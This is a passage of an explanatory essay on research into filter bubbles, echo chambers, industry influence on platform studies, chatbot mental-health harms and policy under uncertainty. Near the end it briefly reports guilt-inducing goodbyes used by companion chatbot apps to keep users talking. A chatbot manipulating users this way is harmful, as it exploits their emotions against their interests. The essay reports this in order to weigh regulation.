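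The definition also counts people who read no online news as outside an echo chamber, and about a quarter of British internet users read none in a typical week. If the combined 7 per cent is a share of all internet users, it is about 9 per cent of those who read any online news (7 ÷ 75). The survey classified whole outlets by their audiences, so it would also miss people who read only the stories they agree with in a newspaper with a politically mixed audience. Even after adjusting for these problems, people in echo chambers would still be a minority. In the United States, the same survey put more than 10 per cent of people in partisan echo chambers.

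Hartmann and colleagues use "echo chamber" for both Sunstein's idea and Pariser's. They therefore treat a cluster of like-minded friends as evidence for echo chambers, even if no algorithm helped to form it, so their count is compatible with the Reuters Institute's conclusion about filter bubbles, which concerns what algorithms do.

Hartmann and colleagues searched for papers that used the words "echo chamber" or "filter bubble", and left out related terms such as "selective exposure" because these returned more than 10,000 results. Many of the studies looked at groups that were already divided, such as supporters and opponents of vaccination, and 54 of the studies covered the United States. The count of 76 studies out of 129 therefore does not mean that there is a 59 per cent chance of finding an echo chamber on a given platform.

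Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues asked more broadly whether using any digital media, from broadband to Twitter, is associated with political changes that help or harm democracy. Only 24 of the articles they reviewed, about 5 per cent, offered causal evidence, which they examined in depth. They recorded the direction of each result but not its size, because the studies measured too many different things to average. A rise in polarisation of 0.03 SD would therefore count as much as a rise of 0.3 SD.

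One experiment on their list shows how much this question differs from Pariser's. Researchers exposed Twitter users to opposing political views, and polarisation increased. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reasonably count this as a harmful effect of digital media, but it fits poorly with the filter bubble claim, since more contact with the other side was supposed to reduce polarisation. In another experiment they cite, news from the opposing side on Facebook did reduce affective polarisation. Their search also ended in September 2021, almost two years before the first results of the Meta election experiments appeared.

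### One user, two verdicts

Of the 129 studies that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 85 analysed data from platforms or browsing records. Most of these mapped who follows, reposts or befriends whom, then looked for clusters of similar people. They usually found echo chambers. The 20 surveys mostly asked people about everything they read and watched, and tended not to find echo chambers. The results of the ten experiments are less clear, because the review describes them as mostly positive in one passage and mixed in another.

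Both kinds of study can be right about the same person. For example, a woman might follow 200 accounts that post about politics, 170 of which share her views. She might also read 50 news articles a week, 35 from a public broadcaster and a city newspaper with politically mixed audiences, 12 from outlets on her own side and 3 from outlets on the other.

| What researchers measure | Her result | In an echo chamber? |
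|---|---|---|
| Accounts she follows | 85% share her politics (E–I index of −0.70) | Yes |
| News articles she reads | 70% come from sources with mixed audiences | No |
| Whether all her news comes from one side | It does not | No |

A network study would place her deep inside a like-minded cluster, while a survey of her news habits would show that she gets news from varied sources. Both findings would be correct, but neither would show whether an algorithm had influenced her, since she may have chosen all 200 accounts herself.

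Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found the same split in their review. Studies of news consumption tended to show that social media and search engines made people's news more varied, while studies of networks repeatedly found groups of like-minded people. The two reviews cover some of the same papers, but the teams searched for studies and sorted the results differently, so the split probably doesn't come from one team's choices.

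The better measure depends on the harm. Someone who worries that the woman will miss important facts should look at the articles she reads. Someone who worries that she will pick up her friends' contempt for the other party should look at the accounts, because contempt spreads more easily through friends' posts than through a broadcaster's report on interest rates.

Each method is also biased in a predictable direction. Survey respondents forget what they read and like to appear open-minded, so they may report more variety than they see. Network studies over-represent the most active users, who are often the most partisan. Some of these studies are also circular, because researchers infer people's politics from the accounts they follow and then report that people follow accounts that share their politics.

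Even among network studies, results depend on which interactions researchers count. People usually repost what they agree with, but a comment may start an argument. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study of the Chinese platform Weibo in which reposting promoted polarisation and commenting fostered consensus. Counting only reposts would have made the platform look more divided.

Dahlgren (2021), in *A critical review of filter bubbles and a comparison with selective exposure*, offers another way to reconcile the findings by separating a claim about technology from a claim about society. He calls the technological claim, that personalisation gives people different information, strong but trivial. He calls the societal claim, that personalisation makes the public more polarised, interesting but speculative. Mathematical models that leave out most human behaviour can produce enormous filter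 bubbles, while studies of real people find few.

Separating the five links is useful because people often mistake evidence for the first for evidence of the last. But calling the first link "trivial" goes too far. Hannák and colleagues had to run thousands of searches to learn that Google changed about one result in ten, mostly because of location. If Google had changed six in ten because of people's politics, the claim about society would have been much more plausible.

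### Whether to drop the terms

Bruns wants everyone, including researchers, to stop using the terms "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" because they suggest that people are sealed off from other views, and he finds little evidence of this. Conspiracy theories about COVID-19 spread around the world, which could not have happened if believers had been talking only to each other. Most people's social media contacts are a mix of relatives, colleagues and old friends, whose politics they may barely notice. In one study, Google News kept sending Americans to the same five mainstream outlets, so the problem was that their news was too similar, rather than too different.

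Committed partisans also see opposing views, and often read the other side to attack it. Dahlgren cites a study in which visitors to white supremacist websites were twice as likely as visitors to Yahoo! News to visit *The New York Times* in the same month. Bruns thinks that hostility towards opponents is often a bigger problem than lack of contact with them, and that the two metaphors have distracted researchers and governments from this hostility.

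This argument against total isolation is convincing, but it also depends on how "filter bubble" is defined. The woman in the example still sees political posts from both sides, but she sees far more from one side than she would if she followed people at random. Dahlgren reports a similar distinction in psychological experiments. On average, people prefer information that supports their views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.46 when the subject is politics, but the evidence that they avoid opposing information is much weaker. These findings count against total isolation and fit one-sided exposure very well.

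A vague label can also refer to a real mechanism. Hartmann and colleagues cite the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who defines an echo chamber as a group that has taught its members to distrust outsiders. Someone in such a group could read the *Times* every morning without believing any of it. By this definition, the partisans whom Bruns describes would be good examples of people in an echo chamber rather than evidence against the idea. Hardly any of the 129 studies measured this kind of distrust, so the question remains open.

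Bruns is probably right that the terms do more harm than good in public debate, where people use them to blame an algorithm for an election without saying what the algorithm did. But dropping them would not settle the scientific disagreement. Researchers would still have to choose between counting accounts and counting articles, and X's algorithm would still have changed whom people followed. It would help more if researchers reported what they measured, such as the share of political posts that came from one side, before deciding what to call it.

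### Research by permission

A review can include only the studies that someone could carry out, and platforms hold most of the data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies can distort the scientific record without anyone falsifying a result. A company can publish its reassuring findings and keep the others private. It can fund honest researchers whose questions suit it, or give outsiders data that could not reveal a problem.

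The last of these is easiest to see in a current project between Meta and the Center for Open Science, an organisation that promotes transparent research. Four laboratories will receive data about teenage users but may not ask for the posts those teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers had found that material bordering on eating disorders made up 10.5 per cent of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3 per cent for other teenagers. Without the posts, the four laboratories could not detect such a difference. If they found no link between time on the platform and well-being, a later review might count that as evidence that the platform is safe.

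Data that a company does share may be wrong. In an earlier programme, Social Science One, academics waited almost two years for Facebook data. They had published several papers before anyone noticed that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say there is no sign that the omission was deliberate, but outsiders had no other source to check the data against.

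They also compare the statistical standards used in different studies. When people left Facebook before the 2020 election, the estimated fall in votes for Donald Trump had a p-value of 0.015, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance 1.5 per cent of the time if leaving had no effect. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised the p-value to 0.076, above the usual limit of 0.05. Meta's researchers had used the 0.05 limit when they reported that Facebook increased turnout, but a looser limit of 0.1 when they reported benefits for well-being. The correction was sensible given how many outcomes the study tested, but the looser limit for benefits is harder to defend. A reader who compared only the conclusions would not notice that the standards differed.

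The 2020 project's appointed observer called its arrangement with Meta "independence by permission". Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the two academics who led the project already had ties to the company.

A good reply is that the team registered its plans before it had the data, and the outside academics had the final say over the text of the papers. Meta could therefore not suppress or reword an embarrassing result. These protections are stronger than those in most research on social media, including most research by the platforms' critics.

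But these safeguards protect the analysis more than the choice of experiment. Registration could not stop Meta from changing the feed during the study, as it did with its emergency measures against false claims, and one of the papers lists three dozen departures from its plan. The best check is an experiment that doesn't need the company's permission, such as the one on X. Like Meta's experiments, it found no effect on affective polarisation, but it did find a shift in political opinions. Company involvement is therefore unlikely to explain all of the null results on polarisation, though the two platforms and their algorithms differ.

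### Ties that papers do not mention

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, tried to measure how common such relationships are. They examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, looking for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within each journal's disclosure period, which is three to five years.

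They found such a tie for 49 per cent of the papers, but only 20 per cent disclosed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a tie. Editors with ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and no paper mentioned this.

The 49 per cent figure covers a wide range of relationships. A paper counts if one co-author once wrote a paper with a Google employee, even if the new paper is about Facebook. Only 21 per cent of the individual authors had a tie. If ties were spread evenly at that rate, a paper with three authors would have about an even chance of including one (1 − 0.79³ = 0.51), so the figure for papers partly reflects the size of research teams. But public records omit much of the money. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had shown only 14 per cent of the years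 in which a company funded an editor.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues have not released their data because it would identify individuals, so nobody else can easily check the count. They did not test whether papers with ties report less harm, but they found that ties were unusually common in research on people who share false headlines and unusually rare in research on how platforms and networks behave. Companies may have steered scientists towards users' mistakes, or may have funded scientists who were already interested in them. Either way, reviewers would find plenty of evidence about users and less about platform design.

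In the earlier review, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found no striking difference in results between articles that declared no conflict of interest and articles without a clear declaration. That comparison works only if authors declare their ties, and many in the leading journals apparently don't, which makes the result less reassuring.

Outsiders depend on companies at least as much when they study chatbots, because hardly any of the conversations leave a public trace. OpenAI used its own software and its own definition of attachment to estimate that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment. Researchers still have only limited legal rights to such data.

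### What reviews of AI count as harm

Reviews of AI are already following the same course. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) sorted 119 papers into five groups. A scoping review maps what researchers have written about a subject, and this one did not assess the quality of the studies.

| Subject | Papers | Main kind of evidence |
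|---|---|---|
| Possible harms in general | 32 | Argument without new data |
| Chatbots as mental health support | 29 | 18 tested replies to invented messages |
| Overreliance in thinking and study | 15 | Mixed, with three experiments |
| Dependence | 36 | 19 surveys that looked for correlations at one time |
| Psychosis | 7 | Six conceptual papers and one test with invented messages |

The verdict depends on a very broad definition of harm, which includes privacy risks, biased answers and lower marks. Even a poor reply to an imaginary suicidal user counts as evidence, though nobody was harmed. If harm meant a measured decline in someone's mental health, up to 72 of the 119 papers would drop out: the 32 general papers, the 18 tests with invented messages, the 7 papers on psychosis and most of the 15 on overreliance, which largely measured thinking or academic performance. The three people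 who chose the papers agreed only moderately on which to include, mainly because they differed over how much harm a paper had to discuss.

Diel and colleagues also left out papers on benefits, and warn readers not to conclude that the risks are greater than the benefits. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, a review with a different purpose, has the opposite gap. Only 3 of its 20 studies of chatbots for counselling mention potential harms, and they do so briefly. A health minister who read one review would get a very different impression from a colleague who read the other, and neither could learn from these reviews whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

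Definitions matter even more for dependence. One study in Diel and colleagues' review found light to moderate dependence in 76 per cent of 1,000 chatbot users. OpenAI's figure for emotional attachment is about 500 times smaller. The two studies covered different people, but they also measured different things. A questionnaire can pick up mild reliance of any kind, while OpenAI used software to look for strong attachment in a single week's conversations.

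Many questionnaires on AI dependence borrow from earlier ones about addiction to smartphones or social media. Suppose a student uses a chatbot for every essay and panics when it is offline, while a widower enjoys talking to a companion app each evening but still sees his friends. A scale based on addiction might classify the student as dependent and the widower as healthy, while a scale based on attachment might do the reverse. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another scoping review, found eight studies of emotional dependence on AI, five of which used an addiction framework to examine something closer to attachment.

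In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) likewise objects that researchers use trust, reliance, attachment and dependence as labels for different processes. Yan assessed 22 empirical records and graded the evidence as weaker in 16 and moderate in 6. Yan selected and graded the papers alone and did not keep a full record of the searches.

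The definition of harm can even reverse the meaning of a result. Diel and colleagues describe a study that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. If dependence is itself a harm, these findings show who is most at risk of it, but if harm means worse mental health, they are evidence against chatbots causing it.

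Reviews of AI in education can draw opposite conclusions from the same well-designed experiment if they measure learning differently. In Bastani and colleagues' Turkish trial, students given ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems than students without it but got lower exam marks, so a review could report a gain or a loss depending on which result it counted.

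## Deciding what to do before the evidence is settled

Legislators can't wait until reviewers agree on what counts as harm, because leaving a technology alone is also a decision. Worry about personalised feeds has already led to laws and bills in Europe and the United States, including one bill named after Pariser's filter bubble.

### Laws against the filter bubble

Senator John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act in 2019. The Senate passed it in July 2024 (Senator John Thune's office, 2024), but it did not become law. On 5 August 2026 a Senate committee unanimously approved it again as part of the Kids Online Safety Act, according to his office's *Thune's Big Tech Algorithm Transparency Bill Unanimously Approved by Committee* (2026).

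The U.S. Senate's proposed *KOSA 2025* (2025) would require platforms to tell users if they rank posts using data people did not deliberately provide for that purpose, such as their browsing history. These platforms would also have to let users switch easily, at no extra charge, to an "input-transparent algorithm", which ignores that data. The alternative feed could still use the accounts a person follows, their search terms and their current location.

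The bill addresses Pariser's worry less well than its name suggests. It covers services that mainly host users' posts and videos, so it appears to leave out chatbots and Google's search engine, which was his original example. The alternative feed also does not have to be chronological. A platform could rank posts from followed accounts by number of comments, and posts that provoke arguments would still rise to the top.

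A similar rule is already in force in the European Union. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling (Article 38, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.

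Experiments give little support to either rule as a cure for polarisation. Moving people to a chronological feed did not detectably change their political attitudes on Facebook, Instagram or X. Turning on X's algorithm did change them, which suggests that the feed people start with matters more than an option they get later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Algorithmic Choice and Transparency Act* (2025) would make the non-personalised feed the default for minors, many of whom are new to a platform. That design is more promising, but the X experiment studied adults, and the chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram contained more posts from untrustworthy sources.

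Both rules also have a justification that doesn't depend on polarisation. Search Engine Land's *Senate bill seeks to compel tech giants to offer ‘unfiltered’ versions* reports that Thune told an interviewer he wanted transparency, choice and control for consumers. A Dutch court reasoned similarly in October 2025, in a case that the digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta. Facebook and Instagram automatically returned users to the profiled feed. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* reports that the court held this to be a prohibited "dark pattern", a design that steers people away from what they want. Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* quotes the court's view that the law exists to give users "genuine autonomy, freedom of choice, and control". Meta appealed, but it changed the settings for Dutch users in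 January 2026, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026).

Privacy is another reason. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) advises platforms to stop collecting data for profiling while someone uses the non-profiled feed.

These are good reasons. People may want to decide how Facebook orders their friends' posts even if the order doesn't affect their politics. But a law meant to give people a choice should be judged by whether those who want the option can find it and keep it. The DSA Observatory's *Investigation* found that access to non-profiled feeds was still limited on Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat.

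User choice can't justify every measure against personalisation. In September 2026 Senator Chris Murphy proposed taxing large social platforms at 10 to 50 per cent if they use personal data to promote content, as MediaPost's *Bill Would Tax Platforms That Make Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) reports. The tax would discourage personalised feeds even for people who like them, so the case for it depends much more on evidence of harm.

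### A rule for acting under uncertainty

A harm can be real and a remedy for it still useless. A simple rule keeps the two questions apart. Act if

probability of harm × share of the harm the measure prevents × size of the harm > cost of the measure.

Suppose, in invented units, that there is a 20 per cent chance that a product does harm worth 100, and that a measure costing 5 would prevent half of that harm. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10, which is more than the cost, so it makes sense to act even though the harm is probably not real. If the measure prevents nothing, the expected benefit is zero, however likely the harm is.

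We therefore also need evidence that the measure would work. With the same probability, size and cost, the measure is worthwhile only if it prevents more than a quarter of the harm, because 5 ÷ (0.2 × 100) = 0.25. Public arguments are mostly about whether the harm exists, and people often assume the proposed measure would prevent it.

How many people use a remedy can matter more than how well it works for them. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), from a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, draws on internal data from Meta and TikTok that emerged in American lawsuits. Often fewer than 2 per cent of minors used the companies' main safety tools, which include reminders to take a break, limits on screen time and parental controls. If a tool halves the harm for the people who use it, but only 2 per cent do, it prevents 1 per cent of the total harm. In the example above, the benefit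 falls from 10 to 0.2. If the tool is on by default and 80 per cent of people leave it on, it prevents 40 per cent of the harm and the benefit is 8. These estimates hold if users are at average risk. If the few who turn the tool on are the most vulnerable, it prevents more harm than estimated here.

Officials can also use the rule to work out what a trial is worth. Suppose they think the measure is equally likely to prevent half of the harm or none of it. On average it would prevent a quarter, so the expected benefit equals the cost of 5, and acting is no better than doing nothing. If they run a trial first, they can adopt the measure if it works and avoid its cost if it doesn't. They have a 50 per cent chance of gaining 10 − 5 = 5, so the trial is worth 2.5 on average, before subtracting its own cost and any harm the measure would have prevented in the meantime.

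The result depends on the estimates used. A large enough estimate of the harm can justify almost any measure, and a ban can look harmless if the calculation ignores what users would lose. Officials should try optimistic and pessimistic figures and see whether the decision changes. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) reports that professional science organisations have made different recommendations about social media and adolescents. The difference may partly reflect disagreement about how much a teenager loses by leaving Instagram, which can persist even when two panels agree on the probability of harm.

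### Is research too slow, or policy too hasty?

In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (2025), Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, and J. Nathan Matias, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argue that research can't keep up with the products it studies. According to a University of Cambridge summary, they want to break a cycle in which technology companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to independent scientists, who lack money and data. Good causal evidence then arrives late or never, which makes it harder for governments to regulate and gives companies even less reason to pay for research. In Nature's *The fight to keep big tech in check*, Orben gives the example of TikTok, which gained 17.7 million monthly users in Britain within two years of its launch there, while collecting good causal evidence from repeated surveys takes years.

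"Fixing the science of digital technology harms" mainly proposes setting a standard of "minimum viable evidence", meaning enough evidence of harm to start testing remedies. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts would set the standard. They would require less evidence if a company obstructs research and keeps its own safety tests secret.

The proposal is more modest than it may sound, because it lowers the standard for testing a remedy, and a test takes fewer resources and is easier to reverse than a ban. Orben is also cautious about the harm itself. She writes that she once had to tell worried parents that the evidence did not show that social media was the main cause of worsening mental health among children. The part of the proposal about secrecy gives companies a good reason to share data. But a secretive company may have a safe product, so secrecy is a better argument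 for a trial than for a permanent restriction.

Matias also wants scientists to collect evidence from the people affected. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* explains the idea with the case of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. Technology companies took years to give the coroner data about what she had seen in her last months. Since a personalised product behaves differently for each user, laboratory tests and population surveys can miss a harm that affects a small group. Matias and Orben therefore propose a public list of possible harms that would be "bad if true". Reported harms would go on the list unconfirmed, and later evidence would move them up or down the list or remove them.

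Such a list would suit rare, severe harms, but it could not show how common they are. A widely reported lawsuit could prompt many similar reports, and people might treat a listed harm as proven. The proposal depends on somebody having the money to investigate entries and the authority to remove false ones.

Orben's earlier paper, *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), gives a reason for caution. It describes how people became alarmed about radio dramas, then television, video games and social media. Each time, politicians asked scientists for answers, and the scientists started almost from scratch, with new theories and methods. Before they had made much progress, a newer technology had become the main worry.

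This history is a reason to lower one's initial estimate of the chance that a new technology is doing great harm. It is weaker evidence that older technologies were harmless, because in Orben's account researchers often moved on before settling the question. Her two arguments are consistent, since in both she objects to research that starts late and starts over with every product.

Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, list errors they don't want researchers to repeat. One is attributing a trend in teenagers' mental health to a single technology. Another is measuring "screen time", which treats an hour of homework, an hour of messages from friends and an hour of posts about self-harm as the same thing. They argue that asking young people how many minutes a day they use AI would be even less informative, because AI will be part of so many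 other products. They also examined 25 influential reviews and found mostly correlational evidence. In two of the meta-analyses, higher-quality studies showed smaller or more consistent effects.

Their examples of failed policies are especially useful because they concern how much of a harm a measure prevents. From 2011 to 2021, South Korea banned children under 16 from playing online games between midnight and 6 a.m., and research suggested that the law had no effect. China limits minors to three hours of video games a week, but one study found no sign that the limit had made heavy play less common. Even someone who was right that games were dangerous could have been wrong to support either law.

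Mansfield and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that weak associations can't justify broad policy changes. A small average effect can hide severe harm to a few people, and a measure with few drawbacks may be worthwhile even if the harm is unlikely. Their argument against blanket age and time limits is stronger, because such limits harm young people who benefit from access and have a poor record. They disclose that two of them are contributing to the Center for Open Science's project with Meta, and that Meta has no say over their work.

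The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. It argues that policy should help to produce evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts can be a reason to speed up research. This approach works best for measures that officials can introduce gradually and reverse.

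### School restrictions

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City announced a ban for elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles a moratorium for all students, as *Education Week* reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*

There is good evidence of the harm these measures are meant to prevent. In the Turkish trial, practising with ordinary GPT-4 lowered pupils' exam marks, but practising with a chatbot that gave hints did not. The trial is therefore stronger support for restricting chatbots that give away answers than for restricting all chatbots. Because it took place in a high school, it provides little evidence about seven-year-olds.

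The share of harm that the restrictions prevent is much less certain, because pupils can still use a chatbot for homework. If 80 per cent of harmful use happens at home, a ban that works perfectly at school prevents at most 20 per cent of the harm. It could do net damage if it ended supervised tutoring by chatbot in the classroom while pupils kept copying answers at home. Supervised exams and written work done in class might protect learning better, because a pupil who copied every answer at home would soon get poor marks.

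New York's ban seems reasonable as a temporary measure for the youngest children. They probably lose little by waiting, and almost nobody has tested how these tools affect children who are still learning to read. The case for a general ban is weaker for older students. They are close to entering workplaces where people use AI, and the hint-giving tutor shows that a less restrictive rule might prevent the same harm.

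### Laws on companion chatbots

New York State's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's Senate Bill 243 took effect in January 2026. Both laws contain several measures, and the decision rule can be applied to each measure separately.

Both states require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. The harm is so grave and the procedure costs so little that the requirement is worthwhile even if it prevents only a small share of deaths. Chatbots also have room to improve, since those in Moore and colleagues' logs discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in little more than half of the cases where users expressed suicidal thoughts. But referrals alone may achieve little, since OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam Raine to seek help. From July 2027, companies in California must report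 how many referrals they made in the previous year. That number will measure how often chatbots suggested help, but not whether anyone got it.

New York also requires companies to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. California requires a similar reminder, along with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are minors. These reminders appear automatically, so they avoid the low take-up that KGI found. They impose little burden, but they probably prevent little harm because most conversations end long before three hours. Allan Brooks, who averaged about 14 hours a day with ChatGPT, might have seen four or five reminders a day, but his mistaken belief was about a mathematical theory, not about whether he was talking to a human. A rule against the guilt-inducing goodbyes that De Freitas found in companion apps would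 target a known tactic more directly, and users would lose almost nothing.

Congress is considering broader measures. In August 2026 a Senate committee advanced four bills on children's safety online, some of which deal with chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The House passed its own package in June by 267 votes to 117. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the House left out a "duty of care", a legal obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps to protect minors from certain harms.

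When nobody knows which remedy works, a duty of care has the advantage of leaving companies, which can test their own products, to find one. But a cautious company may remove lawful and useful material to avoid being sued, or demand proof of age from everyone. In *Tomorrow's U.S. Senate Vote*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, McKinney (2026) objects to all four Senate bills as threats to free expression and privacy. These drawbacks are real and belong on the right-hand side of the rule, but they are hard to quantify, so a rough calculation can easily leave them out.

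### The AI Psychological Research Coalition

A research agenda costs much less than a ban. The AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) announced one after a conference at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October. Psychologists met lawyers, parents and advocacy groups there, as Chatterjee (2026), in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, reported for NPR. SmarterArticles (2026), in *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly*, lists the seven areas in which participants want urgent research:

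- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- learning and other cognitive functions
- relationships and attachment
- identity and the regulation of emotion
- overreliance and dependence
- knowledge and information
- the development of children and adolescents

The coalition also plans shared research facilities and a continually updated literature review. These are easy to support under the decision rule. If better evidence stopped one useless national law or improved one good one, the benefit would be many times the cost.

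The agenda has two weaknesses. First, none of its seven areas covers which remedies work, although some participants promised to help develop safety tests. Second, the coalition combines research with campaigning. Its literature review is, in its own words, "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy", and the coalition plans to coordinate funding and publicity for both researchers and policy groups. At the conference, Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, one of the coalition's partners, declared a public health emergency. Scientists who depend on such partners may find it awkward to publish a null result, much as those who depend on Meta may find it awkward to publish evidence of harm. The coalition could reduce this problem by registering studies in advance and promising to publish every result.

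One of its founders, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein, has already surveyed more than 2,000 American middle-school pupils. More than half were using chatbots, and between two and four children in each classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. Nobody knows how many of those children would have avoided their classmates anyway. If Prinstein surveys the same children each year, he could find out whether chatbot users withdraw from their friends more than similar children who don't use chatbots.

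### Collecting evidence while acting

A government that can't introduce a measure everywhere at once can choose by lottery who gets it first. Suppose a district plans to allow an AI tutor that gives hints in 40 schools. It picks 20 at random to start this year, and the other 20 start next year. At the end of the first year, all the pupils take the same test without AI. Every school eventually gets the tutor, so parents have less reason to object than they would in an ordinary experiment.

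The number of schools matters more here than the number of pupils. If schools' average marks have a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups is about

1.96 × 5 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 3.1 points.

A real improvement of 2 points could easily go undetected. With 200 schools in each group, the margin would be about 1 point. New York City has enough schools for a trial of that size, and Los Angeles could lift its moratorium in stages to allow the same kind of comparison. The design can't show what happens after the second group starts, so it would miss a harm that takes five years to appear.

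Any such trial is more informative if the district first surveys and tests its pupils. Earlier marks would account for much of the difference between schools, which would reduce the margin of error. Questions about chatbot use at home would show whether pupils had moved their use there. A government that bans companion apps for minors could likewise measure loneliness before the law takes effect and again afterwards among young people just above and just below the age limit.

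Researchers also need data that only companies hold. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to give approved researchers access to data for studying risks to society. The law firm Freshfields notes that this applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users. Researchers could use this right to request the kind of data that academics previously got only with a platform's permission.

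The law fits chatbots poorly. It defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' material to the public, whereas a chatbot replies privately. A chatbot that searches the web looks more like a search engine, and ChatGPT is large enough to be covered as one, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of its search feature in 2025. But the duty applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines. Even if the Commission designates a chatbot as a search engine, the company could argue that researchers may study its web searches but not its conversations about loneliness. Chatbots built into a designated platform are easier to bring under the law, but most companion apps are too small to be designated.

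A law written for chatbots could let approved researchers run their own classification software on a company's servers, without copying any conversations elsewhere. It could also require companies to release the results of experiments in which they randomly gave some users a different version of a chatbot. Those results would be more useful than additional logs because they include a comparison group.

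Finally, officials can announce in advance what they will measure and what result would change their minds. Los Angeles, for example, could run its trial the other way round, keeping the moratorium in some schools for another year and lifting it in others. Suppose the district decides beforehand that the moratorium is worthwhile only if it raises marks on an unaided test by at least 0.05 standard deviations. If the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.06 to 0.14, the district keeps the moratorium. If it runs from −0.03 to 0.03, the district ends the moratorium. If it runs from −0.02 to 0.12, the trial was too small to show whether the gain reaches 0.05, and the district extends the trial to more schools.

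Supporters who expect the benefits to appear only after three years would have to say so before the trial begins, so the district could plan to retest the pupils in the third year. Opponents would have to say in advance how large a benefit would persuade them.
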